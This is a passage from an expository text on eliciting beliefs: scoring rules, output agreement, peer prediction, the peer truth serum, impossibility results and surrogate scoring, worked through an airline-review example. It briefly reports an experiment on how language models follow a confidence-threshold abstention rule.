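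Under any form of the rule, the center learns little about the agent's belief. It learns which value she thinks most probable and that her confidence exceeds t if she answers, but only that no answer reaches the threshold if she abstains. The rule also assumes that she knows her own confidence and compares it with t. Moon stated the rule to 12 versions of small open language models. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording and hardly at all to t. According to Moon, four frontier models in an earlier case study abstained more as t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they scored worse than if they had always abstained.

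### When the center sees only a signal of the truth

Often the truth never comes out, but the center obtains some related data. In *Elicitability*, Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023) consider a regulator that asks a drug company what fraction of patients a new drug helps. The regulator can run a trial on only one or two patients, far too few to estimate that fraction. The paper examines how much of the company's belief the regulator can elicit using such a trial.

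They answer that the center can elicit only the agent's probabilities for the data the center will see, along with anything it can calculate from those probabilities. Any given report has the same expected payment for all agents who expect the same data, which is also why a single draw could not separate Ann and Ben.

Suppose the website can check one later flight on the traveler's airline. She assigns probability 0.6 to 60% of the airline's flights going badly and probability 0.4 to 10% going badly. Another passenger is certain that the share is exactly 40%. Both predict a bad flight with probability 0.4, so predictions about one flight reveal the mean of each person's belief about the share but can't distinguish the two beliefs. Predictions about two flights can distinguish them, because the certain passenger puts the chance that both go badly at 0.4² = 0.16, while the traveler puts it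 at 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.22. The difference, 0.06, is the variance of the traveler's belief about the share.

The mode and the median are much harder to elicit when the center can't see the truth. If the share could be anything from 0 to 1, no finite number of flights is enough for either. For the mode, this is because two different beliefs about the share can give the same probabilities to everything the website might observe. Adding a small multiple of their difference to a belief that treats all shares as equally likely makes one share the most probable, while subtracting it makes another share the most probable. The two resulting beliefs still give the same probabilities to the data, so the website has no way to pay for the right mode.

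The amount of data the center needs depends on how the data relate to the truth. If only n values of the share are possible, n − 1 flights are enough to elicit the entire belief. In the airline case, everyone knows that the share is either 10% or 60%, so one flight is enough. For example, a prediction of 40% corresponds to a probability of 0.6 that the airline is poor.

The center can elicit a belief over infinitely many values even if it will see only one observation. Suppose an army numbers its tanks from 1 upward, and the center will see the number of one tank chosen at random. For any m, the center can define a payment of 1 if that number is at most m, −m if it is m + 1, and 0 if it is higher. If the army has at most m tanks, the payment is always 1. If it has more, the payment averages zero, because the m numbers that pay 1 offset the one that pays −m. An agent's expected payment therefore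 equals her probability that the army has at most m tanks. By eliciting this expectation for every m, the center obtains her whole belief about the army's size.

Some kinds of noise in the data do no harm. Suppose the website's flight records are correct 90% of the time and otherwise show the result of a coin toss. The website can reproduce a bet that pays 1 for a bad flight and 0 for a good one by paying about 1.056 if the record shows a bad flight and charging about 0.056 if it shows a good one. The expected payment is the same as with perfect records. But a website that cannot charge its users cannot always reproduce the original incentives. Records that were right only half the time would be useless.

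### Where the incentives fail

These results assume that the agent wants the highest expected payment, that she has no other interest in the matter, and that her report does not change the outcome.

Risk aversion pulls reports toward the middle. Suppose the website pays the quadratic score plus one, in dollars, and the traveler values money by its square root, so each further dollar matters less to her. If she is 90% sure that the airline is poor, her best report is about 83%. This report lowers her expected payment but also reduces her loss if she is wrong. Experimenters often deal with this by using the score as the probability of winning a fixed prize. Her attitude to larger and smaller sums then no longer matters, because she either wins the prize or gets nothing.

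An outside stake in the outcome does not change a risk-neutral agent's best report, since her report does not affect what she gains or loses from that stake. But a risk-averse traveler who owns shares in the airline might overstate the chance that it is poor, so that the website pays her more when her shares fall. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) cites evidence that some experimental subjects hedge like this when they are paid both for a choice in a game and for a stated belief. Paying for only one of the two, picked at random, removes the opportunity to hedge.

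She has a reason to exaggerate if she benefits from what the website does with her report. Suppose the website pays her $10 per point of quadratic score, and a competitor of the airline pays her 4 cents for every percentage point she adds to her stated probability that the airline is poor. If she exaggerates by d, she expects to lose 20d² dollars from the website and gains 4d dollars from the competitor. Her best choice is d = 0.1, so if she believes the probability is 60%, she reports 70%. If the website paid $100 per point, she would exaggerate by only one percentage point. No rate would make her perfectly honest, because a small enough exaggeration always earns her more than it costs.

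Finally, she may be able to influence the outcome the center scores her on. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster expects a score of 1 for an event she is certain about and 0.5 for one she thinks is as likely as not, so she gains by making the outcome more predictable. Pęski and Stewart describe how this can affect a test. Suppose a student earns 1 for a right answer, plus a quadratic score for the probability she states that her answer is right. Her best option has a 40% chance of being right, and she knows that another option is wrong. If she picks her best option and reports 40%, she expects 0.4 for the answer and 0.52 for the stated probability, the same as the traveler who honestly reported 40%, for a total of 0.92. If she picks the option she knows is wrong and reports a probability of zero, she is certain to get 1.

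A different payment removes this temptation. The student states a probability r that her answer is right, and the center draws a random number x between 0 and 1. If x is greater than r, she wins a prize with probability x. Otherwise, she wins it if her answer is right. Her chance of winning is pr + (1 − r²)/2, where p is her true confidence in her answer. This is highest when she reports r = p, where it equals (1 + p²)/2. Because this maximum rises with p, she does best by choosing the answer she is most confident in.

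The method doesn't work for every question about confidence. Pęski and Stewart show that in a test with many questions, no payment for a single number can elicit the probability that the student's score will exceed a fixed cutoff without also distorting her answers. *How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion?* (2026) proposes collecting more reports to avoid the distortion. In the single-question test, the student would state the probability that each option is right, and the center would score all of these reports, whichever option she chose. Her choice of answer then doesn't affect that part of her payment, so even a small reward for a right answer makes her choose the option she thinks is most likely to be right.

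## Paying for information reports alone when the truth stays hidden

If no regulator ever rates the airline and the website can't see the airport's records, the website can score a traveler's answer only by comparing it with another traveler's. Suppose it just asks each traveler whether her flight was good or bad. A mechanism like this, which asks only for the observation, is called *minimal*. It saves travelers the work of making predictions.

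### Paying for agreement

The simplest minimal mechanism is *output agreement*. The website pays a traveler 1 if her answer matches that of a randomly chosen peer, and nothing if it doesn't. The name comes from von Ahn and Dabbish, whose ESP Game is the best-known example. Two players see the same picture, type words that describe it, and score when both have typed the same word. Waggoner and Chen (2013) report in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that the game has collected labels for over one hundred million images.

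If her peers are honest, a traveler who answers y expects to earn exactly the probability that a peer observed y. She should therefore name whatever she thinks a peer most probably observed. Honesty is her unique best reply if, for every observation x she might make and every other value y,

Pr(peer observed x | she observed x) > Pr(peer observed y | she observed x).

This is the *self-dominant condition*, and the argument just given proves that output agreement is strictly proper under it. The mechanism is also *knowledge-free*, meaning the website can run it without knowing what travelers believe. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) points out that the travelers don't need to share a prior.

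The condition is plausible when everyone observes the same thing with little error. Radanovic and Faltings give the example of people in one restaurant who all count its customers. Passengers on one plane who report whether it left on time are a similar case. But our travelers took different flights, and a traveler with a bad flight thinks a peer's flight was probably good. She expects 0.6 from answering "good" and 0.4 from answering "bad", so she lies. After a good flight, she expects 0.85 from truthfully answering "good". If everyone reasons this way, every report the website receives is "good".

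A traveler can expect a higher payment for answering "good" without flying than for flying and reporting honestly. If her peers are honest, her expected payment before the flight is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.76 if she plans to report honestly, compared with 0.80 if she doesn't fly and answers "good".

### What output agreement does elicit

Waggoner and Chen wanted to explain why games such as ESP work so well in practice although their payments can't guarantee honesty. They answer that output agreement elicits *common knowledge*, meaning what all the agents know, know that the others know, and so on without end. They prove that for any question with one correct answer for each possible belief, some output agreement payment has a strict equilibrium in which everyone gives the answer that follows from common knowledge alone. For example, two players who see a picture of a dog both type "dog",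 but a player who recognizes a rare breed gains nothing by typing its name unless she expects her partner to recognize it too. Our travelers have common knowledge that most flights go well, and their answers reflect only that.

The common-knowledge answer isn't the only equilibrium, though, and agents who start from honest answers may not reason their way to it. Here is one of Waggoner and Chen's examples, adapted to the missing suitcase. The suitcase is still at the departure airport with probability 0.40, in the baggage hall at the destination with probability 0.35, and in customs at the destination with probability 0.25. The website asks two employees which airport it is at and pays them if their answers match. The first employee knows the airport. The second knows only whether the suitcase is in customs. If it isn't, he honestly answers "departure", because 0.40 is more than 0.35.

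Suppose the first employee knows that the suitcase is at the destination. She thinks it is in the baggage hall with probability 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58, in which case her colleague will answer "departure". Her best answer is therefore also "departure", although she knows it is false. Since she now gives this answer wherever the suitcase is, her colleague does best to do the same. Both always name the departure airport, even though it is common knowledge that the destination is more likely.

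Waggoner and Chen show that such back-and-forth reasoning converges to the common-knowledge answer when the question asks for an average and the payment falls with the squared distance between the two answers. For medians and modes, the reasoning does not always converge to that answer.

### Scoring the belief behind the answer

Output agreement fails in the airline example because a traveler who had a bad flight expects her peer to disagree with her. Miller and colleagues avoid this with the *peer prediction* method, which they published in 2005. The website, which must know the travelers' beliefs, converts each answer into the prediction it implies, here 40% for "bad" and 15% for "good", and scores that prediction against a peer's answer with a strictly proper rule. With the quadratic rule, it pays:

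| The traveler reports | Peer reports "bad" | Peer reports "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| "Good" | −0.445 | 0.955 |

After a bad flight, she expects 0.52 if she is honest and 0.4 × (−0.445) + 0.6 × 0.955 = 0.395 if she says "good". After a good flight, she expects 0.745 if she is honest and 0.62 if she says "bad".

The general proof has three steps. If peers are honest, their reports are their observations, so a proper scoring rule can treat a peer's report as the outcome. The traveler's expected score is then highest when the website scores her on her true posterior. Stochastic relevance means that each observation leads to a different posterior, so the website uses her true posterior only if she reports her true observation. She doesn't need to know probability theory, as long as she trusts the website to convert her report into the correct posterior.

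A traveler who reports "bad" earns more when her peer disagrees and reports "good" than when her peer agrees, because her answer counts as a prediction that "good" is the more likely report. Her incentives depend on the difference between the two rows. If her peer reports "bad", she earns 0.725 more for saying "bad" than for saying "good", and if her peer reports "good", she earns 0.275 more for saying "good" than for saying "bad". The website would create the same incentives by paying 0.725 for a match on "bad", 0.275 for a match on "good" and nothing otherwise.

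The mechanism therefore sets a cutoff. If the traveler thinks a peer will report "bad" with probability q, she should report "bad" when 0.725q > 0.275(1 − q), or q > 27.5%. This cutoff is halfway between her two possible beliefs, 15% and 40%. Under output agreement, the cutoff is 50%, which is higher than both beliefs, so she always reports "good".

The method fails if the website is wrong about what she believes. The frequent flyer, for example, predicts only 22% after a bad flight. Under the same payments, she expects 0.592 from reporting "bad" and 0.647 from reporting "good", so she lies. Miller and colleagues propose estimating the necessary beliefs from past reviews. Jurca and Faltings (2011), in *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions*, are less hopeful, citing earlier findings that payments can tolerate only small errors in the assumed beliefs and that even this can require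 vastly higher rewards.

### Dividing the reward by the prior

The frequent flyer's 22% is low, but it is well above the 12.5% she started from. A mechanism that rewards answers whose probability has risen would lead her to answer truthfully. The *peer truth serum* does this by paying C/R(r) for a match on the answer r and nothing otherwise, where R(r) is the website's estimate of the prior probability of r and C is a positive constant. Jurca and Faltings introduced this payment for questions with any number of answers.

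With C = 1 and the original airline prior, a match on "bad" pays 1/0.2 = 5 and a match on "good" pays 1/0.8 = 1.25. The expected payments are:

| | Reporting "bad" | Reporting "good" |
|---|---|---|
| After a bad flight | 0.40 × 5 = 2 | 0.60 × 1.25 = 0.75 |
| After a good flight | 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 | 0.85 × 1.25 ≈ 1.06 |

In general, a traveler who has observed x expects Pr(y | x)/Pr(y) from reporting y, so honesty is her unique best reply if this ratio is highest for her own observation:

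Pr(x | x)/Pr(x) > Pr(y | x)/Pr(y) for every y other than x.

This is the *self-predicting condition*. By Bayes' rule, Pr(y | x)/Pr(y) equals Pr(x | y)/Pr(x), so for agents with common beliefs the condition becomes Pr(x | x) > Pr(x | y). Agents who observed x must think it more likely that a peer observed x than agents who observed something else do. The airline example meets this condition because 0.40 is greater than 0.15.

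With two possible observations, the condition holds whenever a bad flight makes a traveler expect more bad flights. With more than two, it can fail, such as when agents think their peers' judgments are biased. Someone who thought a hotel deserved five stars but believes other guests rate harshly might become much more confident that those guests gave it four stars, and only slightly more confident that they gave it five.

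The peer truth serum requires less knowledge than peer prediction, because the website must know agents' prior beliefs but not how much a bad flight changes them. Faltings and colleagues consider this an important advantage, since they know of no practical setting in which all agents would plausibly form the same posterior after the same observation. A common prior is easier to arrange because the website can publish the share of reports each answer has received so far.

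The payment has to be divided by the prior. With two answers, this division puts the cutoff at the prior itself, so a traveler should report "bad" if she thinks a peer's report of "bad" is more likely than 20%. Suppose one traveler reacts so weakly to her flight that a bad one raises her estimate only to 20.1%. The mechanism must still make her prefer to answer "bad". If a good flight lowers another traveler's estimate to 19.9%, it must make her prefer to answer "good". To work however small these shifts are, the mechanism has to put the cutoff at exactly 20%, and so must pay four times as much for a match on "bad" as for one on "good". Faltings and colleagues prove more generally that no other bounded payment works, apart from changes to the scale and an added term that the agent's own answer doesn't affect.

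For the same reason, someone who knows only the prior expects a payment of 1 from either answer. Subtracting 1 from every payment reduces her expected payment to 0. A traveler who observes her flight and reports it honestly expects 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1.0625 = 1.25 before the subtraction and 0.25 after it. However, a match on a very rare answer requires a very large payment, and travelers who agreed beforehand to say "bad" whatever happened would collect 5 each before the subtraction.

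### When the estimate of the prior is wrong

The website's estimate of the prior doesn't have to be exact. In the airline example, the cutoff equals the estimate, so any estimate between 15% and 40% keeps the travelers honest. For questions with any number of answers, Faltings and colleagues derive a margin within which every estimated probability must lie. For the airline, that margin is about 17% of the true value in either direction, which allows estimates from about 16.6% to 23.4%. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is stricter than this example requires.

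Travelers lie when the published share of "bad" is outside the permitted range. Suppose the website starts with no information and sets both shares to 50%, as if it had already received one report of each kind. A match on either answer then pays 2, so even a traveler with a bad flight does best to answer "good". Two "good" answers reduce the published share of "bad" from one in two to one in four, which is within the range, so honesty is an equilibrium in the next round.

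Jurca and Faltings call this *helpful reporting*. Agents report honestly when the published shares are close to their prior. When the shares are far from it, agents may lie, but they never give an answer that is already overrepresented, so their lies move the shares toward what they believe. Jurca and Faltings prove that the published shares eventually converge to the true ones as later agents learn from the honest rounds. They concede that convergence is slower than in a poll where everyone is always honest, because the lies contain no information about what anyone observed.

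The lies help only if the agents' prior is better than the published shares. More precisely, Faltings and colleagues require that, for each answer, the prior and the true share not lie on opposite sides of the published share. If the published share of "bad" is 50%, the travelers' prior is 20% and the true share is 60%, their reports of "good" move the published share away from the truth.

It also matters whose prior the website uses. If it sets R(bad) to 20%, the frequent flyer answers honestly, because she predicts 22% after a bad flight, which is above the cutoff, and 11% after a good one, which is below it. The pessimist predicts 22% after a good flight and so does best to answer "bad" even then.

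### Why the center must know or assume something

Output agreement requires a strong assumption about agents' beliefs, and the other two mechanisms require some knowledge of those beliefs. One of these requirements is unavoidable, because Radanovic and Faltings proved in 2013 that no minimal, knowledge-free mechanism is strictly proper for all agents who satisfy the common belief condition and the self-predicting condition.

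The airline example is enough for a proof. Take any payment τ(report, peer's report), and let B be what a traveler gains by reporting "bad" instead of "good" when her peer reports "bad":

B = τ(bad, bad) − τ(good, bad).

Let G be what she gains by reporting "good" instead of "bad" when her peer reports "good":

G = τ(good, good) − τ(bad, good).

With honest peers, honesty is strictly best in the airline example only if

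1. after a bad flight, 0.40B > 0.60G, and
2. after a good flight, 0.85G > 0.15B.

Now imagine a second country whose airlines are the mirror image of ours, with "good" and "bad" exchanged. With probability 0.8, an airline there has 90% of its flights go badly, and with probability 0.2, only 40%. Travelers in that country also share a belief system and satisfy the self-predicting condition. After a good flight, a traveler thinks a peer's flight was good with probability 0.40. After a bad flight, she thinks a peer's flight was bad with probability 0.85. Honesty in the second country therefore requires that

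3. after a good flight, 0.40G > 0.60B, and
4. after a bad flight, 0.85B > 0.15G.

A website with no information about beliefs must use the same payments whichever country it is in, so those payments must satisfy all four inequalities. Adding the first and the third gives 0.40(B + G) > 0.60(B + G), so B + G must be negative. Adding the second and the fourth gives 0.85(B + G) > 0.15(B + G), so B + G must be positive. B + G can't be both, so no payments satisfy all four inequalities.

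No single cutoff for reporting "bad" works in both countries, because it has to lie between 15% and 40% in the first and between 60% and 85% in the second. The peer truth serum works in both only because the website knows that the prior is 20% in the first and 80% in the second.

Weakening the requirement to "at least as great" doesn't help, because the four inequalities then hold only if B = G = 0, so the traveler's own answer has no effect on her payment. With more than two possible observations, the proof swaps the roles of any two of them, and the terms for the others cancel when the inequalities are added.

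The proof so far compares the traveler with one peer. A website can't do better by comparing her with many, even though their answers together reveal more about the airline. Radanovic and Faltings prove this with a separate lemma, but the reason is easier to see in the earlier proof by Jurca and Faltings, who construct two priors such that an agent who starts from the first and observes "a" has the same posterior as an agent who starts from the second and observes "b".

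The frequent flyer and the pessimist are such a pair. Suppose everyone in one population reasons like the frequent flyer, and everyone in another reasons like the pessimist. The frequent flyer after a bad flight holds the same belief about the airline as the pessimist after a good one. They therefore hold the same beliefs about the flights of any number of honest peers, so any given answer has the same expected payment for both. If "bad" is the frequent flyer's unique best answer, it is also the pessimist's, so the pessimist lies and reports "bad" after a good flight.

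### What each mechanism requires

Radanovic describes the consequence as a price for knowledge-free elicitation, which the center pays either by asking for more or by restricting what agents may believe. For a center that asks only for the observation, the terms are:

| Mechanism | What the center must know | What agents must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Nothing | Their own observation is the most likely one for a peer |
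| Peer truth serum | The prior, approximately | They share a prior, and their own observation gains the most in relative probability |
| Peer prediction | The prior and every posterior | They share all their beliefs, and different observations lead to different posteriors |

A center that can't rely on any of these rows has to ask for something else as well, but it still needs some assumptions. Waggoner and Chen prove a second impossibility result, which covers mechanisms with any kind of report. Suppose one agent is an expert and her peers have observed nothing. Their reports can't vary with what she knows, so a report that is best for her after one observation is equally good after any other. Stochastic relevance fails here, as it does with the side of the cabin. A mechanism whose payments don't depend on the agents' information structure therefore can't be strictly truthful in every situation.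 Radanovic and Faltings's theorem shows that minimal mechanisms fail even when an agent's observation gives her information about her peers.

### Reports coarser than observations

So far, the traveler has observed exactly what the website asks her to report, whether her flight was good or bad. But real flights range from a smooth trip to a night stranded at the airport, and a traveler has to decide where "bad" begins. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies what happens when agents observe a number and may report only "high" or "low".

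In the main example, each observation is the sum of a part common to all agents and a part specific to the agent. Both parts are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. For the airline, the common part could be how badly it treats its passengers in general, and the specific part could be the luck of the particular flight. The website announces a threshold, and travelers are supposed to report "high" if their inconvenience exceeds it.

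Suppose the website uses output agreement and announces a threshold of 0.1. A traveler above the threshold expects a peer to be above it with probability 0.64, and one below it expects a peer to be below it with probability 0.69. These probabilities satisfy the self-dominant condition, so honesty should be an equilibrium under the usual two-value analysis.

But these figures are averages over everyone on one side of the threshold. A traveler whose inconvenience was 0.11 expects a peer's to be around half of that, 0.055, because only half of the variation is common to all travelers. She thinks there is about a 48.5% chance that the peer's inconvenience is above 0.1, so she does better to report "low".

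A threshold is an equilibrium only if a traveler exactly at it is indifferent between the two answers. Let G(t) now be the probability that a peer is at or below t, according to a traveler whose own inconvenience is t. Under output agreement, indifference at t means G(t) = 1/2. In the normal model, this holds only at t = 0, so the website can't sustain any other finite threshold.

Other thresholds drift. If everyone else uses a threshold t, a traveler whose own inconvenience is 2t expects a peer's to be t, so her best reply is a threshold of 2t. Frongillo and colleagues assume that a small fraction of agents adjust in each round. If the common threshold moves 30% of the way to the best reply each time, a threshold of 0.1 rises to 0.13, then 0.17, and passes 1 after nine rounds. By then, fewer than a quarter of travelers report "high", compared with 47% at the start. Eventually everyone reports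 "low". A threshold that starts below zero drifts the other way, until everyone reports "high". Zero is also unstable, because any small error starts the drift.

Correcting for how common each answer is reverses the drift. The peer truth serum does this by dividing the payment by the current share of each answer. Let F(t) be the share of travelers at or below t. A traveler at the threshold expects G(t)/F(t) from "low" and (1 − G(t))/(1 − F(t)) from "high", which are equal only if G(t) = F(t). Frongillo and colleagues derive the same equation for a mechanism by Dasgupta and Ghosh, which uses several tasks and subtracts the share of each answer instead of dividing by it. In the normal model, the only finite solution is still t = 0, but it is now stable. If everyone else uses a threshold of 0.1, the best reply under the peer truth serum is about 0.03, so the threshold moves back toward zero.

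The reports then remain informative, but the website can't set their meaning. Zero is the median of the distribution, so half of all flights end up reported as "high". The website could announce a threshold that makes "high" mean the worst tenth of flights, but travelers would gradually stop using that threshold.

When the distribution is skewed, the equilibrium threshold shifts toward the longer tail. When it has separate peaks, even output agreement can have a stable threshold. Suppose that airlines form two equally common groups, centered at −1 and 1, and that flights within each group differ little. A traveler's inconvenience then tells her almost certainly which group her airline is in, so her observation is nearly two-valued. Frongillo and colleagues find a stable threshold at 0 in this case. With three well-separated groups, they find two stable thresholds, one in each gap. The website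 can choose between the two, but it can't control whether such gaps exist.

They propose asking for a finer answer than the website needs and merging categories afterwards. Suppose the flight-specific part has half the variance of the common part, and travelers may report "low", "medium" or "high". With a mechanism that compares answers across several tasks, the stable thresholds are about −0.5 and 0.5. The website can choose either cutoff by counting "medium" as "high" or "low". When the two parts have equal variance, the three-answer version has only one threshold, at zero. Four answers still work if the website also pays for reports in neighboring categories, and the thresholds are then about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. These figures come from numerical calculations for the normal model, and the website can choose only among the thresholds that the distribution supports.

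## Paying for predictions alone when the truth stays hidden

A website can score a prediction about peers' reports as soon as those reports arrive. A prediction about the airline itself is harder to score, because the website needs a substitute for the truth.

Predictions about peers are also hard to score if the website collects nothing else. Scoring the traveler's 40% requires the outcome of a peer's flight, but the peer has also reported only a percentage, and the website can't infer the outcome from that percentage without the peer's prior.

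### Predicting before and after the flight

Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (2012), get around this by asking for the prediction twice. The website asks the traveler how likely another passenger is to have a bad flight, once when she books and again after she lands. It infers that her flight was bad if her number rose and good if it fell. The original traveler's prediction moves from 20% to 40% after a bad flight, or to 15% after a good one. The same test distinguishes the frequent flyer from the pessimist.

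A bad flight always raises the traveler's prediction if she thinks that θ, the share of the airline's flights that go badly, could have more than one value. Before her flight, she predicts E(θ). After a bad flight, Bayes' rule changes this to E(θ²)/E(θ), which is higher by Var(θ)/E(θ). In the airline example, the increase is 0.04/0.20 = 0.20. A good flight must then lower the prediction, because the two posteriors average to the prior.

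The website pays her the sum of two strictly proper scores, one for each prediction, and scores both against what it has inferred about a peer's flight. Each prediction affects only its own score, and the website uses what it infers about her flight only to score somebody else. So if her peers are honest, she does best by being honest both times. She doesn't need to know her peers' priors, only that a bad flight would raise their predictions as it raises hers.

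The website must get the frequent flyer's first prediction before the flight. If it asks for both her earlier and current expectations after she lands, it will score both answers against the same peer. After a bad flight, her best answer to both is then 40%, so the website can't use the change in her prediction to learn how the flight went. Miller and colleagues had suggested asking agents for all their prior beliefs along with the observation. Witkowski and Parkes show that this also fails if the agents answer everything at once. After a bad flight, the frequent flyer could claim the pessimist's prior and a good flight, and expect the same payment as for telling the truth.

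A travel site can easily ask at booking and again after the trip, and a journal can ask reviewers for an opinion after they read the abstract and again after they read the paper. But nobody can ask smokers for a prediction from before they knew whether they smoked. The method also assumes that only the flight changes the traveler's mind. If she reads on the way home that the airline has grounded half its planes, her prediction may rise even after a good flight.

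### An observation instead of the second prediction

Most travelers would find it easier to say "bad" than "40%". In another version of the mechanism, the website asks for a prediction y at booking and only for the observation afterwards, and calculates the second prediction itself. It sets x = 1 for a report of "bad" and x = 0 for "good", and applies the quadratic rule to

(1 − w)y + wx,

where w is a weight that it has chosen in advance. With w = 0.25 and y = 20%, the calculated predictions are 40% and 15%, exactly what the original traveler believes.

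Moving her first prediction up or down by a fixed amount, say 12.5 percentage points, would give her a reason to misreport it. An honest 20% would become 32.5% or 7.5%, and she would do better to claim 27.5% at booking, which would become 40% or 15%. The weighted average makes this adjustment for her, so she can tell the truth.

Honesty gives her a higher expected score only if the weight w is less than 2g, where g is the gap between her two posteriors, here 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. Let p be her prior prediction. If she is honest, the average squared distance between the calculated prediction and her true belief is (w − g)² p(1 − p). If she instead ignores her flight, always gives the same answer, and chooses y so that the website always scores her on her prior, the average squared distance is g² p(1 − p). Under the quadratic rule, a smaller distance means a higher expected score, so honesty is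 better only if (w − g)² is less than g².

For the original traveler, any weight below 0.5 works. For the frequent flyer, whose posteriors are 22% and 11%, the limit is about 0.22. With w = 0.25, she would do better to claim 16.7% at booking and answer "good" whatever happens. The website therefore needs to know a lower bound on how much a flight changes any traveler's beliefs. At w = 1, it would ignore the first prediction and pay only for output agreement.

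The version with two predictions needs no such minimum, but it relies on people reporting small changes in their predictions. Witkowski and Parkes suggest letting users enter predictions on a scale from 0 to 10. On that scale, the frequent flyer would answer 1 both before the flight and after a good one, so the website could not tell how her flight went. The researchers suggest still paying such a person but not using her answers to score anyone else.

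Both versions handle only two possible observations. They also give the website predictions based on priors that differ from person to person, so Witkowski and Parkes recommend publishing only the share of good and bad flights. Readers can then combine that share with their own priors.

### Correcting the score for an unreliable stand-in

Now suppose the website wants the traveler's probability that the airline is poor. If it scored her prediction against a peer's flight, counting a bad flight as "poor" and a good one as "ordinary", she would report 40%, her probability that the peer's flight goes badly, instead of 60%, her probability that the airline is poor. As a substitute for the truth, the peer's flight has a *false-positive rate* e0 of 0.1, because 10% of an ordinary airline's flights go badly, and a *false-negative rate* e1 of 0.4, because 40% of a poor airline's flights go well.

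Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, leave the stand-in as it is and correct the score. Take any forecast the traveler might give. Let S(1) be the score it would earn under a strictly proper rule if the airline were known to be poor, and S(0) the score if it were known to be ordinary. The website needs two payments, R(1) for when the peer's flight was bad and R(0) for when it was good, that average to the right score whichever type the airline is:

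(1 − e1) R(1) + e1 R(0) = S(1)

e0 R(1) + (1 − e0) R(0) = S(0)

Multiplying the upper equation by 1 − e0 and the lower one by e1, and then subtracting, eliminates R(0). Eliminating R(1) in the same way gives the other payment:

R(1) = [(1 − e0) S(1) − e1 S(0)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

R(0) = [(1 − e1) S(0) − e0 S(1)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

For the airline, the website pays 1.8 S(1) − 0.8 S(0) after a peer's bad flight and 1.2 S(0) − 0.2 S(1) after a good one. With the quadratic rule, a traveler who has had a bad flight can expect:

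| She reports | Score if poor | Score if ordinary | Paid if peer's flight was bad | Paid if peer's flight was good | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.68 | −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

The expected payments are the same as if a regulator had announced the truth. For 60%, for example, 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.6 × 0.20 and 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.28 both equal 0.52. The correction comes from research on training classifiers with mislabeled data, and a website with unreliable flight records would use the same one. It requires the peer's flight to be independent of hers, given the airline's type. It fails if e0 + e1 = 1, because the stand-in is then equally likely to indicate "poor" for both types of airline.

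Noise in the stand-in makes the payments more variable. The difference between R(1) and R(0) is the difference between S(1) and S(0) divided by 1 − e0 − e1, so here it is twice as large as with the truth. It is larger still when the website has only forecasts, the case Liu and colleagues consider. They create a stand-in by tossing a weighted coin. If a peer gives a 60% probability that the airline is poor, the coin comes up "poor" with probability 0.6. On a poor airline, honest peers say 60% after a bad flight and 10% after a good one, so the coin comes up "poor" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40. On an ordinary airline, that probability is 0.15. The error rates are therefore 0.6 and 0.15, and the difference between R(1) and R(0) is four times as large as with the truth.

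### Estimating the error rates

The website doesn't know how often its stand-in is wrong, but it can work this out from how often peers agree across many airlines. Suppose it collects flight reports from three random passengers on each of a large number of airlines. Let π be the share of airlines that are poor, a the probability of a "bad" report on a poor airline, and b the probability on an ordinary one. The website can count how often one passenger, two passengers and all three report "bad":

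- one: πa + (1 − π)b = 0.2
- two: πa² + (1 − π)b² = 0.08
- three: πa³ + (1 − π)b³ = 0.044

These equations give a + b = 0.7 and ab = 0.06, so one of them is 0.6 and the other is 0.1. Agreement among four or more passengers would add no information.

The counts don't show which rate belongs to which type. The website would get the same counts if 80% of airlines were poor and passengers on them reported "bad" only 10% of the time, as they might if everyone reported the opposite of the truth. It therefore also needs to know whether poor airlines are a minority. If they are, ordinary airlines are the more common type, so their rate must be the one closer to the overall average of 0.2. That makes b = 0.1 and a = 0.6, which gives e0 = 0.1 and e1 = 0.4.

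### In what sense honesty is dominant

Because the website estimates the error rates from what peers actually report, the correction adjusts when they misreport. Suppose every peer said "good" after a bad flight and "bad" after a good one. The website would find error rates of 0.9 and 0.6, and when a peer reported "bad", it would pay the traveler exactly what it would otherwise have paid for "good". She would still do best to report 60%. If half her peers lazily said "good" every time, the error rates would be 0.05 and 0.7, and her best report would again be 60%.

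Liu and colleagues therefore call their mechanism dominantly truthful. They mean that honesty does at least as well as any other policy whatever the peers do, and strictly better if the peers' average report is different for poor and ordinary airlines. If the average is the same for both, all reports have the same expected payment. The result is exact with infinitely many agents and tasks. With a large enough finite number of each, honesty is still strictly best as long as the scoring rule penalizes a lie by more than the traveler could gain from errors in the estimates.

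*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 mechanisms, states that honesty can't be a dominant strategy without verification because an agent's reward always depends on other people's reports. Liu and colleagues disagree partly because their definition of dominance allows ties. But they also assume that each agent uses the same strategy for every task and that peers have no side information with which to coordinate, so their guarantee doesn't cover everything peers might do. Suppose all the peers agree to say "poor" for airlines whose names begin with A to F and "ordinary" for the rest. Their reports then match perfectly, so the website calculates that its stand-in never errs, and a traveler who knows about the scheme earns most by joining it.

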